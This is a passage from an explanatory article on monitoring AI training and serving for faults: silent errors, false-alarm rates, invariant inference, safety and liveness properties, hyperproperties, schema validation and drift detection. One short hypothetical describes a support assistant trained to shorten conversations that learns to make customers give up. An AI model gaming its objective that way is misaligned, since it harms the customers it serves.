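# Real-time monitoring of AI systems for errors in training and deployment, and its limits

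## What is being monitored, and how a monitor is judged

Real-time monitoring of an AI system is the automatic checking of its code, hardware, data and outputs while it trains or answers users, so that engineers can find faults in time to correct them. The practice comes from ordinary computing. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time figures about a system, such as counts of queries and errors. These figures can miss faults in AI systems, because a training run can finish on schedule, or a chatbot can answer every request promptly, even when the underlying numbers are wrong.

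A *monitor* is an automatic procedure that observes a running system, checks the observation against a rule, and raises an alarm or acts when the observation breaks the rule. A *fault* is the underlying defect, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a damaged chip, whether or not anyone has noticed its effects. It is easiest to see where faults occur by following one training step and one request to a finished model in detail.

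### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Training starts from weights of no particular use and nudges them over and over. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training language models on clusters of GPUs (the processors that do most of this arithmetic), divides the work on one GPU into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. With the loading of data and the traffic between several GPUs added, a step runs like this:

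1. The program loads a batch of examples. For a language model these are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recent runs typically use 4 to 60 million tokens per batch.
2. In the forward pass, the model turns each stretch of text into predictions of the next token.
3. The program compares the predictions with the tokens that really came next and computes the *loss*, one number for how far off the predictions were.
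4. In the backward pass, it works out the gradient: for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
5. The GPUs exchange gradients. Each one holds a copy of the model and has processed a different share of the batch, so an operation called all-reduce averages their gradients.
6. An optimiser uses the averaged gradient to update the weights, and the next step begins.

After the update, every copy should again hold identical weights. Training code does not normally compare the copies, so if one drifts from the rest, the run continues.

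Large models complicate the exchange. Hugging Face estimates that a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimiser records, while a typical high-end GPU has 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split the model itself across at least fourteen GPUs, dividing some parts and duplicating others, and overlap communication with computation to save time. Each of these optimisations adds code that must track which GPU holds what.

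With almost no extra computation, every training step also yields the loss and the *gradient norm*, the overall size of the correction to the weights. Developers have mostly watched these and the results of periodic accuracy tests.

### One served request

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and a serving system runs the model for users. A router first picks a server for the request. The *harness*, the software around the model, assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the earlier conversation, any tool results and the user's new message. A tokeniser then splits this text into tokens, each represented by a number. In an example from the software company Modular, GPT-5's tokeniser splits a nine-word sentence into ten tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The serving engine schedules the request, usually in a batch with other users' requests, as the cloud company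 Ubicloud describes for the open-source engine vLLM.

The model now computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine draws one token. Two settings commonly shape the draw. Temperature sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given share. An introductory example from the engine's project, vLLM (2025), uses a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. The engine appends the chosen token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. Finally, the tokens become text again.

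Because the model samples its output at random, two healthy runs on the same prompt can give different answers. A monitor therefore cannot raise an alarm merely because an answer has changed, and detecting small drops in quality requires statistics over many answers.

### Where a fault can sit

Both processes run on a stack of software and hardware. The top layer is user code, the script a team writes for its own model. It calls a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies the standard parts of a neural network and the tools for spreading work over GPUs. A compiler converts the framework's operations into faster low-level programs, and a driver sends these to the chip, which does the arithmetic. Besides the stack, the system includes the data, the configuration (every setting that someone can change without rewriting code) and, for a served model, the harness.

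Faults occur at all of these levels. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 training errors that had produced no error message, mostly from the issue trackers of public code projects. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware or drivers for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. One script never cleared the previous step's gradients before computing new ones, so every update to the weights was noisy. In another case, a missing check in PyTorch's compiler caused the model to stop updating after an iteration that ran only the forward pass.

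The causes of errors vary just as widely in serving. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved issues in vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang. It attributes 30.6% to the engine's own logic, 25.5% to its implementation of a particular model, 24.5% to kernels (the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip) and 19.4% to rounding in low-precision arithmetic, with no logical mistake. Both counts cover only errors that somebody noticed, reported and traced. The share of chip faults may be too low, since the effects of a damaged chip are hard to tell from chance and few users report one to a software project.

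Several layers of a single service can fail at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models between August and early September of that year. InfoQ (2025) lists them as a routing error, a wrong server setting and a compiler bug. The harness can also fail on its own. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces later complaints to three changes in products built around the model, while the layer that runs the model was unaffected.

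The problems so far are software engineering problems, though unusually tangled ones. The weights are different because nobody writes them. Hugging Face gives a formula for the number of weights in a simple language model, based on the width of the layers, the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. With a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 32,000 tokens, the model has about 6.6 billion weights. A programmer types those three numbers, and training sets the weights. Someone who reads the code carefully can find out that the script fails to clear its gradients, but not whether the finished model will give sound advice about a drug interaction, since no line of the program deals with drugs. Checking that advice requires an *oracle*, which is any source of the right answer, such as a known result, a second implementation or a human judgement.

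### Three kinds of problem

Crashes and slowdowns are the easiest problems to notice. A GPU may run out of memory and stop the job, or a network link may degrade and double the time each step takes. The system usually produces an error message or timing data, but someone has to know how long a normal step takes to recognize a slowdown.

A *silent error* is a wrong computation that raises no exception and does not stop the program. Web services have them too, and Google counts it as an error when a server returns a success code with the wrong content. A language model's wrong output can look fine. Among the serving issues that Gu and colleagues studied, the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a drop in benchmark accuracy while the text remained superficially valid.

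In a *specification error*, the system does what its designers specified, but they specified the wrong thing. For example, a company might train a support assistant to keep conversations short, believing that short conversations mean solved problems, and the assistant might learn to make customers give up. Every gradient is computed correctly, all copies of the weights agree, and a second run on flawless hardware would produce the same assistant, so comparing computations cannot expose the mistake. Detecting it requires a judgement about what the company wanted.

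Real cases do not always fit into a single group. Jiang and colleagues describe a program that resized images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of the expected 224 by 224, about 21 times as many pixels. Training slowed markedly, which puts the symptom in the first group, but the cause was a silent error, and the loss and accuracy kept changing as they would in normal training. Their count of 88 also mixes two kinds of error. The user-code share includes both coding mistakes and poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, and a poor choice that the code implements correctly is a specification error. The monitor they built does not cover questions such as the choice of training settings. Much of the engineering literature excludes the same kind of question, so a high detection score usually applies only to silent errors.

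### Observation, rule, response

A monitor can observe a system from outside or from inside. Google calls outside observation black-box monitoring, which tests behaviour as a user would see it, and inside observation white-box monitoring, which reads internal metrics and logs. Sending a test prompt to a chatbot every minute is black-box monitoring, while comparing the weights on two GPUs is white-box. White-box monitoring can reveal problems before users notice them, whereas black-box monitoring has the advantage of responding only to symptoms that already exist.

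The rule may be a threshold (alarm if the loss doubles), an equality (two copies must match) or a comparison with a trusted run of the same computation. For some properties, no rule can determine whether they hold while the run is still going, a limit that computing theorists established for programs in general.

A monitor's responses differ mainly in how disruptive they are. The least disruptive is to write a line in a log for someone to read later. A more disruptive response is to open a ticket for the next working day or page an engineer, possibly at night. The monitor can also act without a person, by rolling back to an earlier version of the software or an earlier saved copy of the weights, or by halting the run. A mistaken rollback or halt throws away good work, so automatic action needs a more reliable rule than a log entry does.

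### Four measures

*Detection delay* is the time between the moment a fault first takes effect and the alarm. Milder faults take longer to detect. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on turning reliability targets into alarms, starts with a rule that raises an alarm when the average error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. A total outage triggers this alarm in 0.6 seconds. By the same arithmetic, an error rate of 0.2% takes five minutes to trigger it, and an error rate of 0.05% never does. A mild fault that persists for weeks can do more harm than a short outage.

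A *missed fault* is one that never triggers an alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold generally results in more missed faults but fewer false alarms. Google measures these with recall, the share of significant events that trigger an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a significant event. The ten-minute rule has excellent recall but poor precision, since it could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target.

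*Overhead* is the extra time, memory and money that monitoring uses. Jiang and colleagues found that Python's built-in tracing hook, which reports every function call, slowed training 200- to 550-fold. When they recorded only what their rules needed, the slowdown across nine test programs ranged from unmeasurable to 1.63-fold. The largest slowdowns were on toy models, whose steps already take almost no time.

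### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor performs 1,000,000 checks, of which 5 meet a real fault. It catches all 5 and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of the healthy checks. That sounds like a fine instrument. But there are 999,995 healthy checks, and 0.1% of them is about 1,000, so an engineer receives 1,005 alarms of which 5 are real, or 0.5%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (faults × catch rate) / (faults × catch rate + healthy checks × false-alarm rate).

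When faults are rare, the second term in the denominator, which represents false alarms, dominates. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins that leave ten records each. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms were real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% were real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% had comparatively little effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the 1 in 100,000 false-alarm rate. Axelsson conceded that his starting frequencies were guesses. Different guesses would change the percentages, but false alarms would still dominate as long as faults were rare.

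People stop looking at alarms when there are too many. If the million checks in the invented example take one day, an alarm arrives about every 86 seconds. Google says an engineer can react with urgency only a few times a day, and reports that the team behind its Bigtable storage service once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that did affect users.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two signals agree. If both have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their false alarms are independent, they coincide on one healthy check in a million. However, this rule can miss faults that only one signal catches, and the number missed depends on how many faults each signal catches. The table gives the results for the same million checks and five faults; fractions are averages.

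| Rule | Real faults caught | Real faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal that catches every fault | 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Two such signals, both must fire | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| One signal that catches 80% of faults | 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Two such signals, both must fire | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 76% |
| Two such signals, either may fire | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

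With realistic signals, requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses almost twice as many faults. The assumption that the signals are independent is also doubtful, because loss and gradient norm come from the same batch, and one strange batch can disturb both. If the second signal also fired on one in ten of the first signal's false alarms, there would be 100 false alarms instead of 1, and the share of alarms that are real faults would drop from 76% to about 3%.

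A simpler variant requires one signal to persist, but it can fail badly. Google gives the example of a service that may fail for 0.1% of a 30-day period, about 43 minutes, with an alarm that fires only after ten minutes of continuous trouble. A total outage of five minutes in every ten never triggers the alarm, although each outage uses almost 12% of the 43 minutes. Google recommends checking a long and a short window together, such as the last hour and the last five minutes. The two windows share data, so they are far from independent, and the short one mainly serves to stop the alarm soon after the trouble ends.

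How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each one. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested a monitor for suspicious weight updates that might come from faulty chips. When the monitor raises an alarm, the program recomputes the latest training step. If such a monitor gave a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, it would waste only about 0.1% of the computation. False alarms would be much more disruptive if each one halted the run. The language model BLOOM-176B trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months, and a thousand such alarms would have stopped all the GPUs about ten times a day.

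## Runtime checking before machine learning, and what a monitor can decide (1982–2014)

Every monitor needs a rule to check, and programmers were writing such rules into their programs long before anyone trained large neural networks. An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition that should be true whenever the program reaches that line. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error message. In a training script, for instance, a programmer could assert after each forward pass that the model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, within rounding error. If a bug later makes them add up to 1.3, the run stops there instead of silently continuing with bad numbers.

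However, somebody has to think of the condition beforehand. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues noted that existing programs contain almost no explicit *invariants*, which are rules that should hold throughout a run or whenever the program reaches a given point. They proposed inferring these rules from the program's behaviour.

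### Learning rules from observed runs

Their tool, Daikon, works in four steps:

1. It adds code to the program that records the values of variables, mainly where each function begins and ends.
2. It proposes candidate rules for every variable and for combinations of two or three variables. Examples are "x is never zero", "x is less than y" and "this list is sorted".
3. It goes through the recorded values and discards a candidate at the first violation. Most candidates fail quickly, so they take up little computing time.
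4. It tests whether each surviving rule could be a coincidence, and reports only those that probably are not.

As an example of the last step, suppose a variable can take 200 values, including zero, and was never zero in 100 observations. If all values were equally likely, this would happen by chance with probability (1 − 1/200)^100, or about 61%, so Daikon would not report the rule "never zero". After 1,000 observations without a zero, the probability is about 0.7%, which is below the paper's 1% limit. Ernst and colleagues recommended a much smaller limit for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates could otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

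One of the first programs used to test Daikon added up the elements of an array. It came from a textbook that stated the program's invariants formally, which provided a known answer to compare with Daikon's output. From runs on 100 random arrays, Daikon recovered the textbook's rule that the result equals the sum of the elements. It also found a necessary rule that the textbook had omitted, that the variable N equals the length of the array. But it also reported that N always lies between 7 and 13, which was true only because the test arrays had lengths in that range.

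Accidental rules like this one cause false alarms when used for monitoring. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a stack, a simple data structure, whose tests never stored an empty value. Daikon inferred that the stack never contains one, although the code allows it. Used as an assertion, the rule would stop a correct program when it stored an empty value.

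A bug in the observed runs has the opposite effect: it can remove or weaken a rule that would have caught it. This happened when two programmers used Daikon to extend an undocumented text-replacement program of 563 lines. They expected one array position, lastj, to be less than another, j, whenever a certain function began, but Daikon reported only that lastj was less than or equal to j. When the programmers searched the recorded values for cases where the two were equal, they found calls in which j was 101 or more, although the array had only 100 elements. Some patterns were too long for the array, an error that had apparently gone unnoticed despite 5,542 tests.

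If someone had copied Daikon's weaker rule into the program as an assertion, the bug would have passed that check from then on. The programmers noticed the problem because they compared the inferred rule with what they expected. It is safer to learn rules from runs that engineers already trust and then check other runs against them. Several researchers had used this method to look for bugs in ordinary programs by 2007, and Jiang and colleagues later applied it to neural network training. The method still misses a bug if the trusted runs contain it too.

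### Safety and liveness

Daikon's rules all have one convenient feature: when a run breaks one, there is a moment at which it does so. Some reasonable requirements lack this feature. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference precise. They model a run as an endless sequence of program states, in which the final state repeats forever if the program stops. A property P is the set of runs that meet a requirement. If αβ means the finite beginning α followed by the continuation β, their definitions are:

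- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P.

Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. These are technical terms, and a safety property need not involve danger.

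"No weight ever becomes NaN" is a safety property of a training run. NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer stores for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. If a weight becomes NaN at step 400, the first 400 steps are enough to prove a violation, and nothing later in the run can undo it. "The loss eventually falls below 2" is a liveness property. After 100,000 steps with the loss above 2, the loss could still fall below 2 at the next step, so no finite part of the run is enough to prove a violation.

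Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "training finishes with identical weights on all GPUs" combines the safety property "training never finishes with different weights" with the liveness property "training finishes". A monitor can detect a violation of the safety property when it occurs, but while the run continues, it cannot establish that the liveness property has failed.

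### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, asks which requirements a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch the steps of a program and halt it before a violation. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor observes only one run, so the requirement must be one that each run meets or breaks on its own.
2. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any time. If a run would be unacceptable when it ended now, the monitor must therefore forbid it, even if a longer version of the same run would be acceptable.
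3. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Any requirement that meets these three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The requirement that the loss eventually falls below 2 does not meet the conditions. Under the second condition, the monitor would have to halt training at the first step, because a run that ended there would not have reached the target. If the monitor waited instead, it would never be able to reject a failing run.

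Adding a time limit turns the requirement into a safety property. "The loss falls below 2 within 100,000 steps" is one, because a run that has not reached the target by step 100,000 has broken the rule for good. This is stricter than the original requirement and rejects a run that would have succeeded at step 100,001, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how many slow but healthy runs to reject.

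A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can stop the program but not the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can halt the program before it takes one step too many. The difference matters less for a monitor that only raises alarms, which cannot prevent a training step from taking longer than 60 seconds but can report one that does.

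Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor observes every relevant action. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. However, a program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and the rule must cover them all. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's record of which state it is in.

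### What the theorem does not rule out

Schneider's result applies to monitors that watch a single run and can only halt it, so the shortened version sometimes given, "monitors can check only safety properties", is too broad. Later researchers proved that a monitor which can also withhold or insert actions can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Suppose that every payment must eventually be followed by a delivery. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot guarantee this once the payment has gone through, but one that can withhold actions can hold the payment until the program makes the delivery, and then release both.

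The theorem only rules out certainty, so a monitor can also rely on informed guesses. If an engineer knows from earlier runs that a loss rarely falls again after being flat for 20,000 steps, the monitor can raise an alarm at that point. Some of these alarms will be false, so the monitor has to be judged by the measures of missed faults and false alarms.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it never outputs zero". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it. This limits what can be decided in advance, from the code, for every possible program. It does not mean that nobody can check the behaviour of an AI system at all, although people sometimes draw that conclusion. For example,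 a monitor can check whether the loss at step 400 is NaN by reading one number.

Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs either. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a given rule, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Such a proof covers every possible run. Observation is easier to apply to complicated programs, but it provides evidence only about the runs observed. If no weight becomes NaN during one training run, the same script could still produce NaN weights with different data.

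### Requirements that compare several runs

For some requirements, even a complete record of one run is not enough to tell whether the system complies. Suppose a company serves a chatbot on two kinds of chip and requires answers to the same prompt to be equally good on both. An answer on the first chip scores 7 out of 10. The requirement holds if the second chip's answers to that prompt typically score 7 but not if they typically score 9, and the record of the first run is the same in either case.

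Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such requirements and gave a general theory of them in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce. One of their examples limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. A very slow run can be acceptable if slow runs are rare, so one cannot judge a run in isolation.

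Some hyperproperties are almost as easy to check as ordinary safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider use the term *k-safety* for those whose violations can always be proved with at most k runs. They show that checking such a property amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of a larger system, made of k copies of the original running side by side. A strict version of the chatbot requirement is an example. If the engine always picks the most likely token, the company could require both platforms to produce exactly the same tokens. A monitor would send each test prompt to both and compare the answers token by token, and any difference would prove a violation. In practice this rule would probably cause many false alarms, because small rounding differences between chips can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens ranks first, without making the answer any worse.

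The original requirement, that the answers be equally good, is harder to check if it refers to averages. Clarkson and Schneider note that no finite set of observations can prove a violation of a limit on mean response time, because enough fast responses in other runs could still bring the mean down. The same is true of average answer quality. After a thousand prompts on each platform, a statistical test can show that a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot rule chance out. A monitor can therefore check the requirement if it collects answers from both platforms and its designers accept some rate of false alarms.

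Hyperproperties also required new notation. Engineers often write rules about the order of events in formal languages called temporal logics, but a formula in the standard ones can refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extended two of these logics so that one formula can compare several runs, and gave an algorithm for checking such formulas against a model of a system.

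### The oracle problem

Comparing two platforms can reveal a difference in quality only if someone can score the answers. Elaine Weyuker described the general problem in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs. For some programs, nobody knows the correct output, often because people wrote the program to find it. For others, the correct output could be worked out in principle, but doing so would take too much work. In both cases the tester lacks a usable oracle, meaning a practical way to tell whether the output is correct. Neural network training is an extreme example, since nobody can say in advance what the weights should be after 40,000 steps, or even what the loss should be to three decimal places.

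One standard response is to have a second implementation written, preferably by a different team, and compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong or the instructions were ambiguous, but the comparison does not show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have made the same mistake. Two correct programs can also differ slightly, for example if they add the same decimal fractions in a different order. In the number format that most programming languages use by default, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and a real error smaller than the tolerance will go undetected.

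The other reply uses known relations between outputs, which software testers call metamorphic relations. A tester may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but it must equal the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. In training, changing the order of the examples in a batch should normally leave their average loss unchanged, apart from rounding. These checks need neither the right answer nor a second program, but they detect only errors that break the chosen relation. A sine program that always returns twice the correct value would still give equal results for 37 and 143 degrees.

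Neither reply helps much with specification errors. If two teams are both told to make the support assistant's reward favour short conversations, their programs can agree on every score and pass every metamorphic check even though the instruction is wrong.

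## Watching data and predictions in deployed models (2015–2020)

In the mid-2010s, companies mostly used machine learning for predictions such as which advert a person would click on or whether an email was spam. Teams tested their models before launch on data held back from training. After launch, many relied on ordinary service monitoring, which tracks uptime, response times and error codes. They assumed an accurate model would stay accurate as long as the service around it worked.

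Sculley, Holt and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on their experience at Google. A model depends on data from other systems, whose owners may change them without considering the model. In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers, but its model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The service could still answer every request promptly while its predictions got worse. Correcting an input without notice can also make predictions worse, because a model trained on slightly wrong data has probably adapted to the error.

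Sculley and colleagues concluded that testing the code could not show that such a system still worked as intended, so teams also needed to monitor it live. They suggested watching the systems that supply the data and setting broad limits on the model's actions, such as how many messages it may mark as spam. They also suggested comparing predictions with *labels*, the correct answers. If a filter marks 30% of messages as spam when only 20% are spam, something has probably changed. This check is useful but weak, since a filter that marked a random 20% of messages would pass.

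In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, turned advice of this kind into a checklist of 28 tests. Seven concern monitoring:

1. The team receives a notice when a system that supplies its data changes.
2. Inputs obey known invariants during both training and serving. An adult's height, for example, should be between one and ten feet.
3. Training and serving compute the same value for each *feature*, meaning each input the model uses.
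4. The model, and any table it depends on, is not too old.
5. No NaN or infinite values appear, and the weights stay within plausible bounds.
6. Training speed, response time, throughput and memory use have not become worse, whether suddenly or gradually.
7. The quality of predictions on live data has not fallen.

Ordinary service monitoring covers only the sixth test on the list, which checks for declines in computing performance. When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, several first said they needed no monitoring of their own because engineers responsible for a larger system would notice any problem. But a small system's errors can disappear in the noise of a larger one. Another team realized during its interview that it couldn't detect poor predictions confined to one country. No test on the list was used by more than 80% of the teams. The third, which checks that features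 have the same values in training and serving, was among the least used, although mismatches between the two had caused problems for many teams.

### Checking data against a schema

The second and third tests are the easiest to automate, because they need no labels. Google built a system for this purpose, which Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) described in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. They argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better algorithms. The central idea is a *schema*, a written description of what valid data looks like. Suppose a company predicts delivery times from the distance and the type of vehicle. Validation then works roughly as follows:

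1. The program computes statistics on a trusted batch of data and proposes a schema. Every record has a distance, which is a number between 0.2 and 38 kilometres, and the vehicle is always "bicycle" or "van".
2. An engineer corrects the proposal. The upper limit of 38 is an accident of that batch, like some of the rules Daikon inferred, so the engineer raises it to 60.
3. The program checks every new batch for missing fields, wrong types, values out of range and values it has not seen before. It raises an alarm if a record has no distance, a distance of −1, or the vehicle "scooter".
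4. The engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. A distance of −1 is probably an error code that another program has passed on as a number. If the company has really bought scooters, the schema needs a new entry, and the model probably needs new training data.
5. The program compares the training data with the data that the model receives in service.

The last step catches faults that pass all the earlier checks. If the serving code starts sending distances in miles, a trip of 5 kilometres becomes 3.1, which is a valid number within the permitted range, but the average distance falls by more than a third.

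Such mismatches arise because two separate programs often compute the same feature. Training code may be flexible and slow so that researchers can experiment, while engineers rewrite the serving code for speed. Breck and colleagues recommended logging a sample of live requests, each with an identifier. If the team later trains on those requests, every feature should have exactly the value it had in service. If the team can't match requests this way, it can compare averages, extremes and the share of missing values, but then has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm.

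In their 2017 description of Google's wider machine learning platform, Baylor and colleagues reported a case from the Google Play app store. Some features were present in all the training data but always missing from the serving logs. When the team fixed the mismatch, installations from the store's main page rose by 2%. A fault of this size is easy to overlook because the store keeps working and most recommendations still look reasonable.

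### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Tests for drift in the inputs compare a recent sample with an older one. A common choice for numbers is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

Z = sup over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Here F_p(z) is the share of the old sample less than or equal to z, F_q(z) is the same share for the new sample, and "sup" means the largest difference at any z. Suppose five old deliveries covered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, and five new ones covered 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. At z = 2, the shares are 40% and 0%, a gap of 0.4. No other z gives a larger gap, so Z is 0.4.

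Whether a distance of 0.4 is alarming depends on the sample size. With five deliveries in each sample, chance alone would produce a distance at least that large about 87% of the time. With a hundred in each, that would happen less than once in a million comparisons. With a million in each, a distance of about 0.002 would raise an alarm at the usual 5% level, though a difference that small rarely matters.

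An image has no obvious single number to test, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of reducing images to a few numbers first. The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The changes included adding noise, rotating and shifting images, and removing images of one class, and each applied to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images it targeted. The best method overall used the classifier's outputs, which are ten probabilities per image, one for each class. It ran a separate test on each probability, comparing the old and new distributions. Because any of the ten tests could raise a false alarm, each was limited to a 0.5% false-alarm rate to keep the overall rate at or below 5%.

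The table gives the share of trials in which this method detected the change.

| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated changes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large rotations, shifts and zooms | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Small rotations, shifts and zooms | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Removing images of one class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

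The more images the method needs, the longer a service with few users must wait to detect a change. At 100 requests a day, collecting 10,000 images takes over three months. The method can also miss a change, because many different images can produce the same ten probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely unless someone designed the change to escape detection.

### Rules about the model's answers

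Drift tests are run on whole samples, so they cannot determine whether a particular prediction is wrong. Schemas check single records but work poorly on images, where any grid of pixel values is formally valid. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) instead adapted assertions from programming to a model's inputs and outputs.

The main example is a program that finds cars in video from a street camera. Its developers had trained the model on still images, and it sometimes found a car in one frame, missed it in the next and found it again in the third. Because real cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second, an assertion can follow each detected car from frame to frame and fire if one disappears and returns too quickly, without anyone having to label the video. Other assertions fired when three detected vehicles overlapped heavily,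 when a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner disagreed, or when a heart-rhythm classifier changed its diagnosis and changed it back within 30 seconds. Each took at most 60 lines of code.

Kang and colleagues checked 50 random examples flagged by each assertion. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of the examples contained a real model error, with 96% for flickering cars. This precision is high, but some of the test material was unusually favourable because the television footage came from segments already known to be problematic. The experiment also did not measure recall, and the flicker rule cannot catch every error, such as a car that the model never detects.

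The assertions caught some wrong detections at the 94th percentile of confidence, which a monitor that sent only the model's least confident answers to a reviewer would have missed. The researchers also filled in missing cars from neighbouring frames and trained the model further on 1,000 frames, 750 of which the flicker rule had flagged. The model's score on a standard 100-point measure of detection quality rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. The researchers had not thoroughly tested the assertions in systems that must react in real time, such as self-driving cars.

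### When the correct answers change

All these checks can pass while accuracy falls sharply. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort refund requests into valid and invalid. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and the model has learned this rule perfectly from past decisions. The shop then shortens the period to 14 days but doesn't retrain the model. Customers haven't read the new terms, so they send the same kinds of requests as before.

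| Days since purchase | Requests per week, before and after | Model's answer | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 600 | valid | valid | valid |
| 15–30 | 250 | valid | valid | invalid |
| Over 30 | 150 | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% overnight. The schema check passes because no field is missing or out of range. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new inputs is no larger than chance would produce. The model still classifies 85% of requests as valid, with the same confidence as before, so a test on its outputs detects no change either. Its answers are also perfectly consistent with each other. The distribution of inputs, P(X), has stayed the same, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(Y|X), has changed. No monitor that receives only inputs and outputs can detect this, however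 large the sample.

A drift test can also raise an alarm when the model is making no errors. Suppose the shop keeps its 30-day rule, but after a January sale, 800 of the 1,000 weekly requests arrive within 14 days instead of 600. The distance between the two samples is now at least 0.2, far more than chance would explain, so the test raises an alarm even though the model still gets every request right.

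Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in two real datasets. The first contained photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. When they took the old sample from one half of the rotation and the new sample from the other, the test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The second was the standard division of MNIST into training and test digits, which researchers had generally treated as random. The test detected a difference here too, and closer inspection showed that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In a separate test on the sixes, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was only 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference did not noticeably harm the classifier.

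A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than roll it back automatically, particularly in businesses whose customers change with the seasons.

### Labels and what they cost

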